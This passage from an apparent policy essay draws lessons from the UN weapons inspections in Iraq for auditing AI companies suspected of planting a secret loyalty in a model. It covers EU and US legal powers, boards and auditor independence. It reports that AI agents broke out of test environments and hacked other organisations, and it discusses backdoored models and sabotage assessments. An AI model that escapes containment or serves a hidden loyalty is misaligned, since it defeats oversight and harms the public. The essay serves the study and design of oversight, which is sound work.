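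Iraq had therefore had a month to prepare. Duelfer, who led the weapons experts on these visits, reported that the sites outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. The visits confirmed that the inspectors could enter, but did not take Iraq by surprise.

The Washington Institute warned in an analysis that the deal would teach Iraq that obstruction works, and would soon lead to another crisis. The crisis came within six months, when Iraq stopped inspections on 5 August. Iraq stopped monitoring too on 31 October. It gave way in November to avoid air strikes, but UNSCOM reported the next month that Iraq was still not cooperating enough. The United States and Britain began bombing just after the inspectors left. Iraq then said it would not even discuss their return until sanctions ended.

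The threat of force had got inspectors into buildings several times, but the bombing left them with no access for almost four years. Duelfer told the senators in March 2000 that he did not expect the new inspection body, UNMOVIC, to be effective. He proved too pessimistic, largely because the threat of force returned. Blix thought the American military build-up was the main reason Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002. The build-up also limited their time, because the war began after they had worked for only three and a half months.

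Regulators should therefore choose penalties that keep a company under pressure while the audit continues. A company that has paid a fine may have no further reason to cooperate. If the regulator instead suspends the company's newest model until the auditors finish, the company loses money every day it delays them.

### Staff and intelligence from governments

UNSCOM also needed governments for its daily work. It began with no regular budget and relied on donations, matched by money from frozen Iraqi assets. Governments lent it equipment and most of its staff. Ewen Buchanan, for example, recalled in an interview for the Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that UNSCOM had asked the British Foreign Office to find someone for the post he took. UNMOVIC later wrote that many countries sent their best experts in the early years but less experienced people as time went on.

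Some of the people sent to inspect Iraq worked for intelligence services. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that certain inspectors had a "dual function", though he did not know how often this happened.

UNSCOM also began its own eavesdropping. According to a January 1999 Washington Post article, which Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, the idea came from Scott Ritter, an American inspector. In 1995 he asked Israeli intelligence for radio scanners and recorders, and Ekeus approved their use the next year. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks, as Time reported, and recorded the coded messages of Saddam Hussein's security forces. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings.

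Some messages warned Iraqi sites that inspectors were coming, or told staff to hide things. Decoding them took too long to help that day's inspection, but the inspectors learned from them how the hiding worked.

The security forces used the same radio frequencies to guard Saddam, so the recordings could also help anyone who wanted to overthrow him. In March 1998 the United States took control of the operation. It installed automatic equipment that sent the messages to its National Security Agency, and it decided what to pass on to UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy. UNSCOM could not independently find out what the Americans were withholding.

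The story became public in January 1999, when *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) described the operation in the Boston Globe. According to press reports cited by Arms Control Today, the information had also helped the United States choose targets for the December bombing. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that UNSCOM had helped anyone spy. American officials argued that they had been helping UNSCOM do its job and that any other information they collected was a bonus.

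This defence has some merit, because Ekeus had approved the first recordings and had told Council members in early 1997 that they might reveal more than weapons secrets. But it does not cover a separate operation the Washington Post reported that March. American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that UNSCOM did not know about this operation and that it had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department would not comment on it directly.

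Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies, and now it could point to evidence. An AI company would have a similar complaint if its auditors used software from an intelligence agency or a competitor. The company should be allowed to examine any device or program that the auditors connect to its systems.

### What UNMOVIC changed

The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel Established Pursuant to the Note* (1999), produced that March by a panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim, recommended that the inspection body employ more of its own staff, have an independent source of money and draw its own conclusions from aerial and satellite images. It also recommended that the relationship with intelligence providers be "one-way only". The Council created UNMOVIC that December, largely following these proposals.

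| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly lent by governments | Mostly UN employees on fixed-term contracts |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then 0.8% of Iraq's permitted oil sales | A share of oil sales from the start |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for the rest | Several weeks for everyone |
| Equipment | Mostly lent by governments | Mostly its own, including a screening laboratory |
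| Satellite images | From governments | From governments and commercial suppliers |
| Base outside Iraq | American base in Bahrain | Cyprus |
| Intelligence | Shared in both directions | Governments inform the inspectors |

UNMOVIC did not apply the last rule rigidly. Blix acknowledged that it had probably told governments whether their tips had led to anything.

The reforms made experienced staff harder to find. Few people have made chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and they come from a handful of countries, whose governments had been lending them to UNSCOM. UNMOVIC kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. Its divisions competed for experts because it had too few to run inspections and write reports to the Council at the same time.

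UNMOVIC was also less independent of the Council than UNSCOM had been. France, Russia and China abstained on the resolution that created it, and according to a Washington Institute forum report, the new rules emphasized supervising the chairman more than controlling Iraq. Blix was already resisting members who wanted to exclude experienced inspectors to please Iraq.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that inspectors would also learn less if governments gave them intelligence and heard nothing back. If a government never learns whether a tip was right, it can't tell which informants to trust, and it may keep sending tips from bad ones. Inspectors who report what they found may get a better tip in return. The institute said many of the most successful inspections of the 1990s had depended on such exchanges.

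Blix defended the one-way rule mainly by arguing that the inspectors worked for the Security Council, not the CIA. The Amorim panel also pointed out that governments share more with a body that keeps secrets well. The two sides were closer than they seem, because the panel allowed inspectors to discuss a tip with the government that sent it, and the institute opposed using inspections as cover for spying.

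It is hard to say which approach found more, because there were no hidden stockpiles left for UNMOVIC to find. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix reported that intelligence had been useful and had once led UNMOVIC to documents. UNMOVIC's independence did not convince everyone. The Inquiry found that in November 2002 British officials wanted UNMOVIC to "bolster its credibility with some in the US".

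### What could the EU demand from an AI company?

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the makers of general-purpose AI models to hand over documents and information. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the EU market. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or giving misleading answers.

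The Act's rules on general-purpose models do not give the Commission a right to enter premises, although its competition inspectors and the officials who supervise the largest online platforms have that right under other EU laws. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, may partly fill this gap, because it gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over a finished product, such as a chatbot, if the same company made both the product and the model behind it. Under EU product law, these powers include unannounced inspections, but they would not let officials enter an office in San Francisco.

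The Commission would therefore depend heavily on what the company sent. It could ask for the logs of a training run, but the company's own staff would collect them.

The first test of these powers may come soon. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, and in October the Commission asked both companies for more information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

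Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. This exemption should not protect a company that has released a model with a secret loyalty. But it could protect a company that used the model only internally, for example to help train later models, which might then acquire the same loyalty.

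### What could the US government do?

The US government has shown that it can act faster. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

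Losing its best products for 19 days probably worries a company more than a possible fine several years later. The government could get auditors in the same way, by keeping a model off the market until the company opened its training records. But the framework is about testing models before release, and testers who can only question a model may well miss a secret loyalty. The public also knows little about how the framework operates. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

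### Courts, prosecutors and boards

American courts have the strongest power to force entry. A judge can issue a search warrant that lets federal agents take servers and documents without the company's consent. But investigators must first show probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. UNSCOM never had to show probable cause, and a vague tip probably wouldn't be enough for an auditor to show it.

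Planting a secret loyalty may not itself be a crime, either. Prosecutors might have to rely on a related offence, such as defrauding customers or investors by lying about the model. They could also use a subpoena, an order to hand over documents, which usually requires less evidence than a warrant but lets the company do the searching itself.

A board of directors can bring in auditors without proving a crime. It can order staff to cooperate and dismiss a chief executive who refuses. But it needs support too. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Like the Security Council, the board had legal power but lacked the united support it needed to use that power.

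A company's voting rules also affect what its board can do. Fortune reported in October 2026 (*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*) that a trust whose members may not directly hold Anthropic stock elects most of the company's directors, and that a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

If auditors suspected one of the founders, outside shareholders could not outvote the founders to force an inquiry. The directors the trust chose could still order one, so the auditors would need their support. An auditor at any company should find out who can remove the directors before relying on the board for protection. But the founders' control also gives Anthropic some protection from investors who might put profit before safety.

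### What outside reviewers have seen so far

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues propose four levels of outside audit for leading AI developers. These range from a review of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They recommend the lowest level for leading developers in general and the second level, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced ones.

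These recommendations are reasonable for a company that is honest but might be careless. If the executives are the suspects, the auditors need something close to the fourth level, which no company has publicly accepted.

Reviews so far have mostly relied on the company's goodwill. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI let METR read some of the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR could not check the answers independently, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. Later that year METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work, including passages Anthropic had withheld from the public.

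Lawyers from the firm WilmerHale saw more of a company's internal records when OpenAI's board hired them to examine Altman's dismissal. They read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, but OpenAI published only a summary of their findings. Outsiders can get deep access when a board wants them to, though this inquiry covered the leaders' conduct and not the contents of a model.

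Auditors of AI companies would probably face a worse version of UNMOVIC's staffing problem. The people who know most about training advanced models work for the companies that make them. According to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

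A competitor of the audited company could lend engineers to the auditor, as governments lent weapons experts to UNSCOM, but those engineers might take trade secrets back to their employer. The auditor should instead employ its engineers directly and bar them from joining a competitor for a time afterwards. It could accept tips from competitors but should tell them as little as possible in return.

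Companies could pay for the higher salaries, provided they don't choose the auditors. Auditors hired by the company would have a reason to avoid findings that might lose them the contract. Iraq's oil sales paid for the later inspections, but Iraq could not hire or dismiss an inspector. A 0.1% levy on the sales of a developer that sells $50 billion a year would raise $50 million annually, enough to pay 50 engineers $1 million each.

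### When the government shares the executives' aims

All these arrangements depend on the government wanting to find the loyalty. But executives might have planted it to serve a head of government, or officials might discover it and decide to use it. The government could then keep prosecutors away, classify the evidence, or threaten to withdraw the company's export permissions if the company let auditors in.

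Two studies from a research event that Uppsala University held in April 2026 used a database of 99 arrangements for checking compliance with arms control treaties. One of them, *Who Watches?* by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that countries inspected each other in 58 of the 61 arrangements under two-country treaties. International bodies accounted for only 21% of all the arrangements, but for 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenge inspections.

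The figures suggest that governments prefer a neutral body when an inspection amounts to an accusation. But 13 is a small number, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that countries have historically not requested challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. An American AI company backed by the White House would have about as powerful a patron as there is.

Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin by overseeing AI companies directly while they prepare an international inspectorate. This is probably the quickest start, but it fails if the government is part of the problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no country has to make an accusation. This would help detect large secret projects, but training a secret loyalty into an AI might take too little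 computing to trigger an inspection.

A better protection is to let the auditors turn to several authorities, any one of which can act alone. Suppose there are four, and each independently has a 50% chance of helping. The auditors have about a 6% chance of getting help if they need all four to agree, and about a 94% chance if they need only one. UNSCOM depended on several authorities at once when it needed new enforcement measures, because any permanent member of the Security Council could veto them.

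The real chance would be lower than 94%, because a determined government could put pressure on several authorities at once. Federal judges are independent, but they rely on marshals from the Justice Department to enforce their orders. Most American states elect their attorneys general, who do not answer to the president, but Congress may override the state AI laws they enforce. The European Commission is harder for the US government to pressure, but the company could stop selling in Europe, or the United States could threaten trade retaliation.

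A foreign government would also have its own motives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China, in which each could independently check the other. China would have good reason to expose an American model that secretly served an American president. But the United States would suspect Chinese inspectors of spying, and UNSCOM's history suggests that this suspicion might be justified.

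The auditors can prepare for this by keeping some evidence out of any one government's control. A government could use export controls to stop a company from depositing its model weights abroad. It would have less reason to block the deposit of fingerprints of the weights and training logs, because nobody can reconstruct a model from a short string of characters. If courts or regulators in several countries held the fingerprints from the day of release, the government and the company could not later substitute a clean model without someone noticing.

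The auditors also need the right to report what they find. If they may report only to the company or only to one government, whoever receives their reports can silence them. The law or the auditors' contract should let them send their findings to several authorities at the same time, including at least one that the national government does not control.
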